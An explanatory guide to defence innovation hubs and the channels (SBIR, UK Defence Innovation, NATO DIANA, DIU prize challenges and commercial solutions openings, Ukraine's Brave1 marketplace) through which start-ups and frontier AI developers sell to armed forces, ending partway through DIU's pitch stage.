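# Defence innovation hubs, start-ups and the supply of frontier AI to armed forces

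## Why armed forces buy from start-ups

A defence innovation hub is a public body that finds technology in start-ups and commercial firms and helps armed forces test and buy it. The best known is the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War) opened in Silicon Valley in 2015. France, Canada and Germany have since opened their own. Hubs exist because civilian firms now make much of what armed forces want, but the ordinary way of buying weapons keeps most of those firms out. Companies that build the most capable AI models have recently become suppliers too, and several of the usual assumptions about start-ups do not hold for them.

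### Technology with two uses

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Saildrone, a Californian company, builds uncrewed vessels that carry cameras, radar and other sensors and stay at sea for months, which suits both ocean scientists and navies. Its founder, Richard Jenkins, recalls in CBN News' *Silicon Valley's Defense Tech Boom Fuels Pentagon Push to Field New Weapons* that when he approached the US Navy in 2013, people there "literally laughed at me". The vessels now help US forces track ships and smugglers, and one of the newer ones has launched missiles in a Navy exercise, with people still deciding when to fire.

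Capella Space sells pictures from its own satellites. In February 2022 those pictures showed the public that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, according to an article in the defence-policy magazine War on the Rocks, co-written by someone who had served at DIU. The article lists both companies among those whose founders had never imagined a military customer, which is hard to reconcile with Jenkins's visit to the Navy.

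Start-ups appeal to defence ministries because others have already paid for most of the development of their products, and civilian demand keeps those products improving. But rivals can buy them too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, opens *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) with the concern that strategic competitors have better access to advanced commercial technology than ever before. The advantage then goes to whichever force adopts the technology first, and defence ministries are slow to adopt new things.

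### A requirement, a budget line, a competition

Ordinary procurement starts from a need. Before the 2025 reforms, if the US Army wanted a new radar, it first had to write a document describing the gap in its abilities and possible ways to fill it, then a second one setting out what the radar must do and how well. A council of senior officers had to approve both. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists complaints that approval was slow because it rested on consensus, and that the analysis addressed gaps somebody had already reported. An invention that nobody had thought to ask for therefore had no obvious way into the process.

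Next the radar needed a line in the budget. The Pentagon's budget cycle dates from 1961, when Robert McNamara was Defense Secretary, and each cycle typically begins more than two years before the money is available, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on budgeting. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, complained in 2019 that this lead time delays digital technology. Defenders of the cycle answer that officials can shift money between purposes and send Congress amended requests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)*, which also reports the complaint.

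Firms then bid under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules, and the winner became the prime contractor, which answers to the Pentagon for the whole system and hires subcontractors for the parts. Few firms can fill that role. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), two decades of mergers reduced more than 75 defence firms to five: Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics and RTX (formerly Raytheon). The U.S. Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* (November 2025) also reports a fall to five, but from 51 prime contractors after the Cold War.

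This process is fairly sensible for a submarine. No civilian market makes attack submarines, so someone has to specify one and pay for the design, and taxpayers have an interest in knowing what it cost. But the process is slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), which covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, reports that the average time for a major programme to deliver a capability has risen to over 12 years, and GAO expects it to rise further. An enemy takes weeks, sometimes days, to find an answer to a newly deployed system, according to Hamutal Meridor, president of the Israeli military-software company Kela Technologies, whom JNS's *DefenseTech Week* quotes from a conference in December 2026. Meridor sells to armies and has an interest in making this point, but Ukraine's experience supports it. Ukraine now buys through a decentralised digital system that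 some observers liken to Amazon.

### What puts start-ups off

For *Military Acquisitions* (2017), GAO asked 12 innovative companies that did not usually sell to the Pentagon what deterred them. Their answers included complexity, long timelines, unstable budgets and worries about intellectual property. One company calculated that a Pentagon proposal took 25 full-time employees, 12 months and millions of dollars, compared with three part-time employees, two months and thousands of dollars for a commercial bid on a similar product. These figures come from a single company and are nearly a decade old, so they are better treated as an illustration than as an estimate.

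Waiting for payment is probably the worst part of selling to armed forces for a start-up. It depends on investors' money and usually has to raise more every year or two. A customer who loves the product but cannot pay until the budget after next does little to help it raise that money.

On many contracts the Pentagon pays a contractor its costs plus a fee, so it needs to know what the costs were. It therefore holds large contractors to the Cost Accounting Standards, a federal code for assigning wages, rent and overheads to each contract. A firm that sells software to banks at a fixed price has no reason to keep its books that way, and would have to build a second accounting system just to sell to the Pentagon. US law defines a nontraditional defence contractor as a firm that has not held a Pentagon contract under full cost accounting standards in the past year. Firms of any size can qualify,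 and Microsoft counts as nontraditional in GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025).

Congress has since lowered this barrier. The defence authorisation act of December 2025 exempted contracts below $35 million from the standards, up from $2.5 million, as Nextgov/FCW's *NDAA* (2026) reports. It also exempted nontraditional contractors as a class, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*. For contracts signed after June 2026, firms need not certify their cost data below $10 million, four times the old limit, as another law firm explains in Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

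Disputes over intellectual property will be harder to resolve through legislation, because both sides have a decent case. When the Pentagon buys a weapon, it generally buys some rights to the contractor's technical data. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) points out that it needs this data to maintain the system. For a start-up, the same data may be most of what the company is worth. The Pentagon's strategy promises newcomers lower barriers, but it also promises military mechanics the "operator's manual" so that they can do repairs without the manufacturer. One option is an other transaction agreement (OTA), a US agreement outside the standard procurement rules that lets the two sides negotiate terms, including data rights. GAO's auditors accept that OTAs draw in new firms, but warn that they can weaken oversight of what contractors charge.

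Lock-in between the Pentagon and its big contractors is another barrier, though no particular rule creates it. *Defence innovation and procurement reform* (Kapstein, Ospital and Wolff, 2026) describes how, after years on a programme, a contractor has staff and knowledge that serve only the Pentagon, and the Pentagon cannot easily switch to another supplier. A newcomer with a better product still has to break up that arrangement.

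### Where the research money is

At the same Israeli conference, Matthew Shortal, DIU's principal deputy director and chief commercial officer, used spending figures to argue for looking beyond the largest defence contractors. According to the organisers' account in JNS's *Military innovation largely driven by startups, Pentagon official tells Tel Aviv audience*, the five largest US defence contractors put $11 billion into research and development in 2025, while venture capital put in $49 billion and the five largest technology firms spent $293 billion.

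These figures measure different things. The $11 billion looks like research that the contractors fund themselves. If so, it leaves out the research the Pentagon pays them to do under contract, which is how most major weapons are developed. *The War Unicorns*, from the newsletter Defense Tech and Acquisition, also distinguishes start-ups that bring private capital from firms that rely on government-funded or reimbursed research. Counting publicly funded work, the primes may well do far more research than $11 billion suggests.

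The $49 billion is investment, which pays for factories and sales staff as well as laboratories. It matches the data firm PitchBook's total of $49.1 billion for venture deals in defence technology. According to Defense News' *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (2026), that total includes companies whose main markets are civilian. CB Insights, a rival data firm with its own classification, arrives at $17.9 billion. S&P Global (2026) counts $10.63 billion of private equity and venture money going into aerospace and defence companies worldwide, which would put investors roughly level with the five contractors. The amount depends heavily on who is counting, but PitchBook's total rose by about 80% in a year and the other two more than doubled.

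The $293 billion covers everything the technology firms work on, from phones to advertising to data centres, and little of it is meant for military use. It is still the most telling of the three figures, because it shows how much useful research now happens without the Pentagon funding or steering it. This shift was already under way by 2017, when GAO contrasted 200% growth in private research spending with 10% growth in the Pentagon's.

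The Pentagon still buys little from start-ups. Sarah Pearson, DIU's chief of strategic initiatives, told CBN News that less than 1% of its budget goes to venture-backed start-ups. Axios' *Defense-tech diversifies as "voracious" investors pour in* (2026) cites a figure of 0.5% of contract money for the firms in a ranking of the hundred leading venture-backed national-security companies.

### How the hubs arose

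In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, then Defense Secretary, announced a strategy of answering Russia and China with new technology, much of it developed commercially. The following April his successor, Ash Carter, opened a "storefront" for it in Mountain View, California, called Defense Innovation Unit Experimental. At first the unit mostly made introductions. In 2016 it began awarding prototype agreements through a fast competition it had designed, and this became its main business.

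The Defense Innovation Unit stayed small for years. Other parts of the Pentagon supplied more than 90% of the money for its prototypes up to 2023, and an openly partisan War on the Rocks article describes officers whose careers suffered for having served there. The war in Ukraine, with its small drones and commercial satellites, improved the unit's standing. In December 2023 Congress required its director to report directly to the Defense Secretary, and its available funding rose from $185 million in fiscal 2023 to $983 million in fiscal 2024. By then the Air Force, Navy and Army had hubs too, called AFWERX, NavalX and the Army Applications Laboratory.

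Other countries have taken up the idea. France opened its Agence de l'Innovation de Défense in 2018, Canada its Defence Innovation Secure Hubs in November 2025, and Germany its Innovationszentrum Bundeswehr in February 2026, while India launched a joint programme with DIU. Israel's defence research directorate differs from these hubs in that it also runs major missile programmes, but it seeks out start-ups on a large scale. According to Globes' *Defense Ministry orders boost Israeli startups*, it made deals with 152 companies in 2025, almost half of them at the earliest stages of funding, and it runs a "green track" with less paperwork and, in some cases, faster payment.

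There is some evidence that a hub helps firms win military contracts. Kapstein and colleagues compared 115 firms with products in DIU's catalogue, which lists successful prototypes for other Pentagon offices to buy, with 456 similar suppliers outside it. Over the year of listing and the year after, listed firms were about 11 percentage points more likely to win a Pentagon contract, and the value of their contracts rose several-fold. The comparison adjusts for sector, location, size and patents, but it can't fully adjust for the possibility that DIU picked firms that were about to do well anyway. It also can't separate the effect of the catalogue from that of the earlier prototype work.

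### Prototype and production

A prototype agreement pays for a trial, which may be of a proof of concept, a model, or a commercial product in a new military use. Production means buying in quantity, with the training, spare parts and repairs that troops need for years afterwards. If a firm won its prototype agreement in a competition and the trial succeeded, the Pentagon may give it the production work without a second competition, but is not obliged to.

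The trial usually runs on money that a hub or an interested command already has. Production needs a budget line, which brings back the two-year cycle. If a service waits for a successful trial before it requests funds, the firm is left with a proven product, a payroll and no order, perhaps for two years or more. People in the field call this gap the "valley of death". DIU officials told GAO that even when a prototype works, the programme office may struggle to secure long-term funding. In the Navy's search for a small underwater vehicle, two prototypes succeeded in 2019. One took until 2023 to reach a production contract, and the other was still only "available". The act of December 2025 set up a programme inside DIU to help promising products reach production, and the House Armed Services Committee's *Reforming Acquisition to Deliver for Our Warfighters* presents it as a bridge over the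 valley.

### The makers of frontier AI

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current ability. These models are dual-use, since a program that summarises customer complaints can also summarise intercepted messages. Hubs can deal with such companies under existing categories, and to some extent already have. Google is among the 115 catalogue firms in the study by Kapstein and colleagues, and it alone accounts for about 84% of the group's average patent count.

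These developers are nonetheless in a different position from Saildrone. Most of their revenue is civilian, so the valley of death is little threat to them. A start-up that has spent its investors' money on a military product can hardly refuse the Pentagon's terms, whereas a developer with a large civilian business can afford to lose the contract, though refusing may harm it in other ways.

The product is also different. Saildrone can fit a vessel with the sensors a navy asks for, but an AI developer trains one general model for all its customers. The developer may adapt it somewhat for a military customer, but the underlying model stays the same, and a new version replaces it within months. Armed forces therefore cannot write requirements in the old way, fixing performance years ahead. The dispute over intellectual property is also more intense, because the model's weights, the learned numbers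 that make it work, are the company's most valuable asset, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company.

Frontier developers publish rules on how customers may use their models, including some on weapons and surveillance, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can enforce them. Military customers are used to deciding for themselves, within the law, how to use what they buy.

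## Choosing a way in: grants, accelerators, investors, prizes and marketplaces

Before a company sells anything to armed forces, it usually has to persuade someone in defence to pay for a study, buy some of its shares or try its product. Governments now run a confusing number of schemes for this. The schemes differ in who may apply, how much money they offer, how soon the company meets soldiers who might use its product, and what the company gives in return, which may be shares, rights in the technology or a good deal of unpaid work.

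Nearly all of these routes require a minimum technology readiness level (TRL), a rating from 1 to 9 of how finished a technology is. At level 4 the main parts work together in a laboratory, at level 6 a prototype works in realistic conditions, and at level 9 the system has been proven in use.

### American research awards

The Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) dates from 1982. Every US agency that spends at least $100 million a year on outside research must set aside 3.2% of that money for small firms. The government takes no shares in return, so people often call the awards grants, although the Pentagon's are contracts that require firms to deliver work.

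The programme is authorised until 30 September 2031, but it recently lapsed for six months. Its authority expired on 30 September 2025, and President Trump signed the renewal on 13 April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). Agencies made no new awards during the lapse, according to Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). AFWERX, the Air Force's hub, had chosen to fund some projects in 2025 but had not yet signed the contracts. Its *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Q&A* (2026) says that whether these went ahead would depend on the budget and on whether the office that had wanted the technology still did, so a start-up that had already hired for the work could not count on the award.

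SBIR awards come in phases. For the Air Force, AFWERX's *Get Funded* lists up to $323,000 for Phase I, a feasibility study lasting at most six months, and up to $2.1 million for Phase II, a prototype built in up to two years. Awards can be much smaller than these limits. For example, Jaxon (2026), an AI company, announced a Phase I award of $74,931 from the Space Force's branch of AFWERX. Since 2020 AFWERX has signed more than 9,400 contracts worth $7.47 billion, an average of about $800,000 each.

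Once a firm has won a Phase I or Phase II award, Phase III gives any government contracting officer the legal right to buy the resulting work from it without a competition. For a small company, this may be worth more than the award itself. Phase III survived the lapse because it carries no SBIR money.

The Air Force's open topics attracted commercial firms to the programme by letting them propose their own products and explain how the Air Force might use them, whereas in an ordinary topic an official describes what is wanted. Under the 2025 rules described in AFWERX's *Open Topic*, Phase I gave a firm three months and up to $75,000 to find an end user and a programme office willing to sign a memorandum stating their intention to work with it. Without the memorandum, the firm could not apply for Phase II. Much of Phase I therefore paid firms to look for a customer, and a firm that already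 had a signed memorandum could skip it.

AFWERX is now replacing these with "focused" open topics, each tied to a gap in the Air Force's abilities. It expects to offer fewer topics and wants to make larger awards that are more likely to end in use. That's a reasonable aim, but it brings back some of the old difficulty of funding inventions that nobody had thought to ask for. From fiscal 2027 a firm may also submit only one proposal per topic.

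Applicants to AFWERX have decent odds by the standards of public funding. AFWERX reports roughly 10,000 to 12,000 proposals and 1,200 to 1,800 awards a year, though the wording leaves unclear whether the proposal figure is annual. The success rate is between 10% and 18% if it is, and double that if it covers two years. Most awards take three to nine months to arrive, according to *AFWERX, SpaceWERX open new SBIR/STTR solicitations following reauthorization* (Clouse, 2026).

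Ownership rules can disqualify applicants. The firm may have no more than 500 employees, US citizens or permanent residents must own at least 51% of it, and it must spend the award in the United States unless it gets an exemption. The U.S. Congress' *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (2026), which renewed the programme, tightened the rules on foreign ties. An agency must now refuse a firm if it finds a security risk linking the firm to anyone on any of eight government lists, including the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Agencies examine a firm's investors, debts, patents, staff and joint ventures. They may tell a rejected firm why, and the firm can apply again.

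GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (November 2026) reports that five agencies vetted over 28,000 proposals in fiscal 2024 and 2025 and identified more than 1,700 possible foreign risks, or about six for every hundred proposals. One involved a researcher who was then a professor in China, and another a company that had not disclosed a foreign business entity. Agencies can accept a risk with conditions, so a flag didn't always mean refusal, but the new law gives them less discretion.

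The intellectual property terms are generous to start-ups, especially compared with ordinary weapons contracts, where data rights are a source of dispute. The government gets a limited licence to use the technical data and software that a firm produces under the award, and it may not disclose them, according to the DoW Office for Small Business Innovation's *Data Rights*. This protection lasts 20 years from the award, after which the government may use and share the data for its own purposes, but not commercially.

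Firms that have completed a Phase II or are still in one can seek larger awards. The Air Force's Strategic Funding Increase adds $3 million to $15 million if the firm raises more than that from investors or other government budgets. The 2026 act created a larger strategic breakthrough award of up to $30 million, with a dollar-for-dollar match. For Pentagon awards, a senior acquisition official must commit to including the product in a future spending plan, and a fifth of the match must come from other Pentagon funds, so in practice a firm needs a buyer before it can get money meant to help it reach one.

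Under the statute, an agency can spend up to 0.5% of its whole budget for outside research on strategic breakthrough awards. The Congressional Research Service describes the limit as 0.5% of the agency's SBIR funds, which is about a thirtieth as much. The statute governs, and its limit also makes more sense. An agency with $10 billion of outside research could spend $50 million a year on these awards under the statute, but 0.5% of its SBIR funds would be only $1.6 million, far too little for one full-size award.

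### One door in Britain

For British firms, the difficulty used to be working out whom to approach. The Ministry of Defence had an accelerator, its own innovation unit, a team inside its purchasing agency and further units in the individual services. On 1 July 2025 it put them under one new body, UK Defence Innovation (UKDI), with a protected budget of at least £400 million a year, as the ministry announced in *Launch of new body to harness innovative tech for the UK's Armed Forces*. UKDI also has regional teams to look for small companies and university spin-outs.

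*Same, Same but Different?*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, welcomes the single point of contact but has reservations about centralisation. Several independent hubs waste money by duplicating one another, but they also try different ideas with different suppliers, whereas a single hub can lock the forces into its own view of the future. In favour of centralising, the commentary argues that Britain's purchasing rules have evolved to minimise risk, and that only a body with a real budget, close to the centre of the ministry, has much chance of changing them.

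The ministry planned for UKDI to be fully operational by July 2026. It was already working in February 2026, when UK Defence Innovation's *UKDI launches new phase of fast paced innovation competition* invited proposals in seven areas, including drone navigation without satellite signals and sensors for interceptors. But the competition doesn't establish that the merger was complete. RUSI noted at UKDI's launch that the new body's relationship with most of the older units was still vague. Only the accelerator was clearly going to become part of it.

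In this British competition, UKDI expected bids of up to £350,000 and set a ceiling of £1 million. Bids were due on 12 May and work was to start in September. Projects had to reach TRL 6 within six months and be ready for manufacture at scale within about a year. UKDI would not fund paper studies or products that needed no further development. The terms suited a fairly narrow group of companies, those with a partly working product and a plan to manufacture it.

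### The odds at DIANA

An accelerator gives firms a modest payment, training and introductions, and sets them a deadline. NATO members agreed in 2022 to create one, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), which takes firms from across the alliance. Each year DIANA publishes a set of military problems and chooses companies to work on them for about six months. The companies can use 16 accelerator sites and more than 200 test centres.

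DIANA received 3,680 proposals for its 2026 programme and chose 150 companies from 24 countries, an acceptance rate of 4.1% (NATO DIANA, 2025). Each company received €100,000. During the year DIANA moved 15 of the 150 into a second stage, Mission Track, with up to €300,000 more and another five to seven months of help towards adoption (NATO DIANA, 2026). About one in 245 proposals therefore led to both payments.

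| Stage of DIANA's 2026 programme | Companies | Share of previous stage | Share of all proposals | Money for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 3,680 | | 100% | none |
| Accelerator | 150 | 4.1% | 4.1% | €100,000 |
| Mission Track | 15 | 10% | 0.4% | up to €300,000 more |

All of this money comes to at most €19.5 million, so an average applicant among the 3,680 proposals could expect to get back about €5,300 at most. That pays for about two and a half weeks of work by an engineer who costs a company €100,000 a year. Applying could easily cost more, because a proposal has a short form and a longer one, and firms that pass the written rounds then present to a panel. For money alone, most applicants would be better off calling customers.

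Most applicants' odds differ from the average, though. A company whose product closely answers one of the published problems has far better odds than one that stretches to fit. It should probably apply, while a company that would have to reinvent itself for the call probably should not. The delay between applying and starting also matters, as applications for the 2027 programme closed on 3 July 2026 and the work starts in January.

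The stronger case for DIANA is what it offers besides cash. Companies can use test centres that a small firm could seldom book alone, and some take part in military exercises. DIANA's purchasing arm, the Rapid Adoption Service, lets NATO members test and buy its companies' technology through a shorter process, sometimes without a further competition. According to NATO DIANA (2026), by January 2026 members had adopted the technology of more than 25 of its companies "or tested" it in operational settings. Because that figure combines adoption and testing, it is a poor guide to sales.

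Access can also cost money. Brainport Eindhoven's *DIANA aims to convert European innovations into military capability* reports a warning about companies that spent a lot of capital on demonstrations "that don't lead anywhere". Before agreeing to show its product at an exercise, a firm might ask whether any of the officers attending has a budget to buy it.

DIANA's conditions are light. It takes no shares and, according to NATO DIANA's *FAQ*, no rights in a company's intellectual property. A firm must have its main place of business in a NATO country and be majority-owned and controlled by nationals of NATO countries. The annual calls are for technology at TRL 4 or above, according to NATO DIANA's *DIANA's Challenges for 2027 have launched!*, and universities and charities cannot apply. Companies of any size can apply, but the programme suits small firms new to defence. The 2026 group includes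 27 companies from the UK, 26 from Canada and 25 from the US, together just over half the total, according to DSEI Gateway's *NATO DIANA downselects record number of companies for 2026* (2025).

Ukrainian companies fell outside the ownership rule. In October 2026 DIANA and Ukraine signed a memorandum that will let them develop and test technologies together, according to NATO (2026).

DIANA has also begun to run quicker calls for nearly finished products. The first, in spring 2026, was for AI software to help NATO's operational command plan and carry out operations. The software had to be at TRL 7, meaning that a prototype had been shown to work in its real setting. DIANA chose ten companies, whose tools should work alongside the Maven Smart System, the AI platform that the command already uses, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO taps AI firms to revolutionise decision-making for military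 operations*. Each company received €100,000, which it must spend on demonstrating its software in a cloud environment, including paying the cloud provider. DIANA may then award a contract without another competition.

### Investors with a public purpose

A grant or an accelerator payment will not cover the cost of a factory. A company that wants to build one needs investors, who take part ownership in return. If a start-up worth €8 million raises €2 million by issuing new shares, the investors own a fifth of it, and the founders then answer to people who expect to sell that stake at a profit.

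Some of these investors are backed by governments. In-Q-Tel is a not-for-profit investment firm that the CIA helped found in 1999 to give US intelligence agencies early access to commercial technology. It typically takes a small stake in a company and pairs it with paid work to adapt the product for an agency. Even a small investment can matter, because private investors take it as a sign that an agency has looked at the technology and has a use for it.

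In October 2026 the Pentagon made an agreement with the CIA and In-Q-Tel, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. In-Q-Tel will scout for companies and vet their technology in the Pentagon's six priority areas, which include applied AI, quantum technology and hypersonic weapons. The Pentagon will then look for an office willing to take on the technology that passes, and the two plan joint pilot projects. Michael Dodd, the assistant secretary responsible, will judge the first year by whether tested prototypes reach field evaluations with the military's operational commands.

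The second half of that bargain matters more to a start-up. In-Q-Tel has long been able to find good companies, as have many others in defence, but companies lack an office that has agreed in advance to be their customer. Dodd's measure of success stops at field evaluation, however, so the partnership could meet it without anyone placing an order.

The NATO Innovation Fund is separate from DIANA and works like an ordinary venture fund, except that governments supply its money. Twenty-four allies had committed more than €1 billion to it by 2024. The United States, Canada and France were not among them. The fund buys shares in young technology companies and in other venture funds, and it can wait longer than most private investors for a return. A company it backs still has to find a military customer, because the fund does not buy products.

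Taking investment can affect a company's eligibility for grants. A US company that sells most of its shares to foreign investors, even those from allied countries, becomes ineligible for SBIR awards. One that remains mostly American-owned may find that private capital helps it qualify for larger SBIR awards, because the capital counts towards the required matching funds. DIU is also trying to involve investors directly. Its Bridge Program is looking for investment firms that back defences against drones at sea, as part of an effort to bring in more new suppliers able to work on classified problems.

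### Prizes

In a prize challenge, a military body publishes a goal, companies build something to meet it, and those that do best get paid. A company gives up no shares, but it pays to build its entry and may get nothing.

DIU has used prizes heavily in 2026. The largest sums that ExecutiveGov reports are these:

- $100 million for uncrewed boats that each carry at least two drones able to strike, with a separate $200 million for later prototypes or production;
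- up to $250 million for cheap, long-range precision weapons launched from the ground, covering both the prize and the work that follows;
- $100 million for low-cost surveillance systems.

A smaller challenge offers $5 million for equipment that boats can carry, and DIU runs another with the Navy to find and disable mines.

One of these challenges has a budget several times the total DIANA paid out in its 2026 programme, but a company should find out how much of that is prize money and how much depends on winning a later contract. The drone-boat challenge makes this unusually clear because its follow-on money has a separate budget line. That partly addresses the problem of successful trials that have no follow-on funding.

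Prizes can be expensive to enter. A firm cannot enter a boat that launches armed drones unless it already has one or has the money to build one quickly. Prizes therefore favour companies with venture capital or an existing product to adapt, and they can suit larger firms too. A start-up with a good idea and six months of cash may be better suited to DIU's other method, the commercial solutions opening, which starts with only a short brief.

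Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has put nearly all drone and counter-drone programmes under one manager, Owen West, who directed DIU until recently. A company that wins a DIU drone prize will probably also need to persuade West's new office to buy its product.

Europe has a smaller version, BraveTech EU, which the European Commission and Ukraine launched in July 2025. According to the European Defence Agency, it takes start-ups and other firms at TRL 4 or above through two phases. Phase I consists of five-day events called DefTech Forges, where teams work on a set problem with soldiers and engineers and then pitch to a committee. Each cycle has two Forges, and three teams at each win €120,000 apiece.

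Phase II tests the six winners in two field campaigns. Four teams advance to the second campaign with €300,000 each, and two of them win €500,000 each at the end. Teams cannot enter Phase II directly.

A team that wins everything in BraveTech EU collects €920,000. A team that wins a Forge can expect about €490,000 on average if all six have equal chances, compared with about €130,000 for a company that has just entered DIANA's accelerator. The gap exists because BraveTech EU concentrates its money on a few teams and lets soldiers eliminate the rest, while DIANA gives smaller sums to many companies. BraveTech EU is also much narrower, with only six teams a cycle for a whole continent. The agency plans several cycles between 2026 and 2028.

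### Ukraine's marketplace

Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, is a partner in BraveTech EU and also runs its own grants. These range from 500,000 to 8 million hryvnias (somewhat under $200,000) and increase with technical readiness, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects*. They are available from the concept-testing stage, which is earlier than DIANA or BraveTech EU accepts. The ministry has also begun licensing designs that the Ukrainian military developed, including an interceptor drone, so a Ukrainian firm can sometimes start from a working weapon.

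Brave1's marketplace lets Ukrainian units choose products for themselves, whereas armies generally decide centrally what their units will have. Brave1 approves the products and lists them online. Units pay in hryvnias or in "ePoints", which they earn in combat and can spend only on the marketplace.

Petrov, in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*, gives the tariff as Brave1's director, Andriy Hrytseniuk, described it:

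| Verified action | Points |
|---|---|
| Inflicting a casualty on enemy forces | 12 |
| Immobilising a main battle tank | 20 |
| Destroying a main battle tank | 40 |

Units also earn points for some actions that harm nobody, such as using an uncrewed vehicle for a supply run that soldiers would otherwise have made.

The tariff awards points only for results that someone can verify. A destroyed tank earns twice as much as a stranded one, which the enemy may recover and repair, and slightly more than three casualties do. A unit presumably earns little for holding a stretch of front with few targets. Because points buy equipment, new drones go to units that have shown they can use them, and those units can then earn still more. But a unit that scores badly because its sector is hard or its equipment poor could go short of equipment. The ministry uses the rankings partly to guard against this,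 by studying the best units' methods and finding what needs fixing in the worst.

Changing the points awarded for each action also changes what units want to buy. If supply runs by robot earn points, commanders have a reason to want supply robots, and manufacturers will hear about it from customers long before a ministry could write a requirement. The main ethical worry is that awarding points for casualties gives soldiers a material reason to prefer one lawful target over another, and possibly to take a doubtful shot. Checking each claim guards against invented kills but does much less to counter that incentive.

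The marketplace gives a company paying users now, while the other channels mostly offer the prospect of them later. If a drone fails against new jamming, orders stop and the maker knows why within days. But sales can depend heavily on a few large customers. In one month units earned 914,101 points, and two formations, a special operations centre of the security service and a drone brigade, earned 18% of them. Losing a customer of that size would noticeably reduce a supplier's sales. A product that earns its buyer no points, such as a better radio, has to compete for hryvnia funding.

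### Which company should use which channel

None of these routes suits the large AI developers well. They have too many employees for SBIR, can raise more from private investors than DIANA spends in a year, and already have a finished product. They need an agreement and permission to run that product on military networks. For other companies, the choice depends mainly on how developed the product is and who owns the company.

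| Type of company | Best first channel | What it gains | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-owned, up to 500 staff, civilian product that might suit the military | SBIR, going straight to Phase II if an Air Force office will sign | Up to $2.1 million, strong data rights, later sales without competition | Months of waiting; strict checks on foreign ties |
| British firm with a partly working prototype | UK Defence Innovation | Typically up to £350,000 and one point of contact | Six months to reach TRL 6 |
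| Small firm in a NATO country, TRL 4 or above, no military contacts | DIANA | Test centres, mentors, €100,000 | One chance in 25 |
| European or Ukrainian team with equipment ready for rough handling | BraveTech EU | Field trials with soldiers; up to €920,000 | Only six teams a cycle |
| Ukrainian developer at an early stage | Brave1 grant, then the marketplace | Rapid feedback and direct orders | Small grants; demand follows the points tariff |
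| Firm that needs many millions before its first sale | In-Q-Tel or the NATO Innovation Fund, alongside private investors | Capital and credibility | Gives up shares; foreign owners can rule out SBIR |
| Well-funded firm with working hardware | DIU prize challenge | The largest sums, some with follow-on money reserved | Pays for its own entry |
| Large commercial firm or frontier AI developer | DIU's commercial solutions opening, or direct negotiation | A negotiated agreement for an existing product | Has to settle the terms of use |

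## Winning a prototype agreement from the Defense Innovation Unit

DIU does most of its buying through the commercial solutions opening (CSO), a competition in which firms answer a broadly stated problem with a short brief, then a pitch, then a proposal. The winner gets a prototype agreement in the form of an OTA, generally for no more than two years. DIU's *Commercial Solutions Opening* (2026) sets out the current rules, which took effect on 13 March 2026.

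The odds are a little worse than at DIANA, but there is far more money. In fiscal 2024 DIU published 27 problems, received 2,436 proposals and signed 81 agreements, according to Beck's *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, the testimony that DIU's director at the time gave Congress in May 2025. That is about one agreement for every 30 proposals, against one place for every 25 at DIANA. The average agreement was worth about $5 million. (Some of the 81 probably answered proposals from the year before, so the odds are approximate.)

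### Where the problems come from

A project starts when part of the Pentagon brings DIU a problem. DIU's staff work out what this partner needs and check that commercial firms could supply it. They then publish the problem on DIU's website as an "area of interest" and invite briefs.

GAO gives the example of Harmonious Rook, a project to detect deliberate interference with satellite navigation. The Air Force and other agencies wanted to try commercial data. DIU found that several companies analysing geographic data could do the job, and many of them had never worked for the government. The partner told GAO that it would have struggled to pick a supplier without DIU because the industry was changing so fast.

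DIU says it writes areas of interest broadly so that firms can offer things its staff have not thought of, but some are still quite specific. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, which closed on 24 September 2026, sought AI software to merge video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports into a constantly updated picture of threats from space and missiles. That description leaves the solution open, but DIU also wanted new data to reach the user within five seconds, and ideally two, and documentation that would let officials evaluate the models and their training data. An AI company that keeps its training data secret may want to consider whether it can meet the documentation requirement before it starts a proposal.

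This first stage takes about ten days, according to GAO. A company that has been talking to DIU for months therefore has a real advantage over one that first hears of a problem when DIU publishes it. DIU encourages such talks and accepts questions before, during and after a competition.

### The brief

DIU strongly recommends, but does not require, a limit of five pages or fifteen slides. The company describes its technology and how it applies to the problem, and marks what is proprietary. It must make clear whether it is offering an existing product or one it still has to develop. It also briefly describes the money it has raised or its sales, and how it brings products to market.

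DIU's evaluators assess whether the brief is relevant to the problem and whether the approach is technically sound, new or little used in government, and a compelling answer. They also consider whether the project would further DIU's general mission of getting commercial technology into the armed forces, although DIU does not mention this in the problems it publishes.

DIU judges each brief on its own merits rather than against the others. But it routinely receives more good briefs than it can fund and reserves the right to limit the number of pitches, so it can find that a brief has merit and still not invite the company to pitch.

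### The pitch

A company that gets through presents in person or by video. It has to give a rough price and a provisional schedule, and state which intellectual property the work involves and how it wants to restrict the government's use of it. DIU weighs these along with the technology and the company's commercial viability, which it may check using outside market research.

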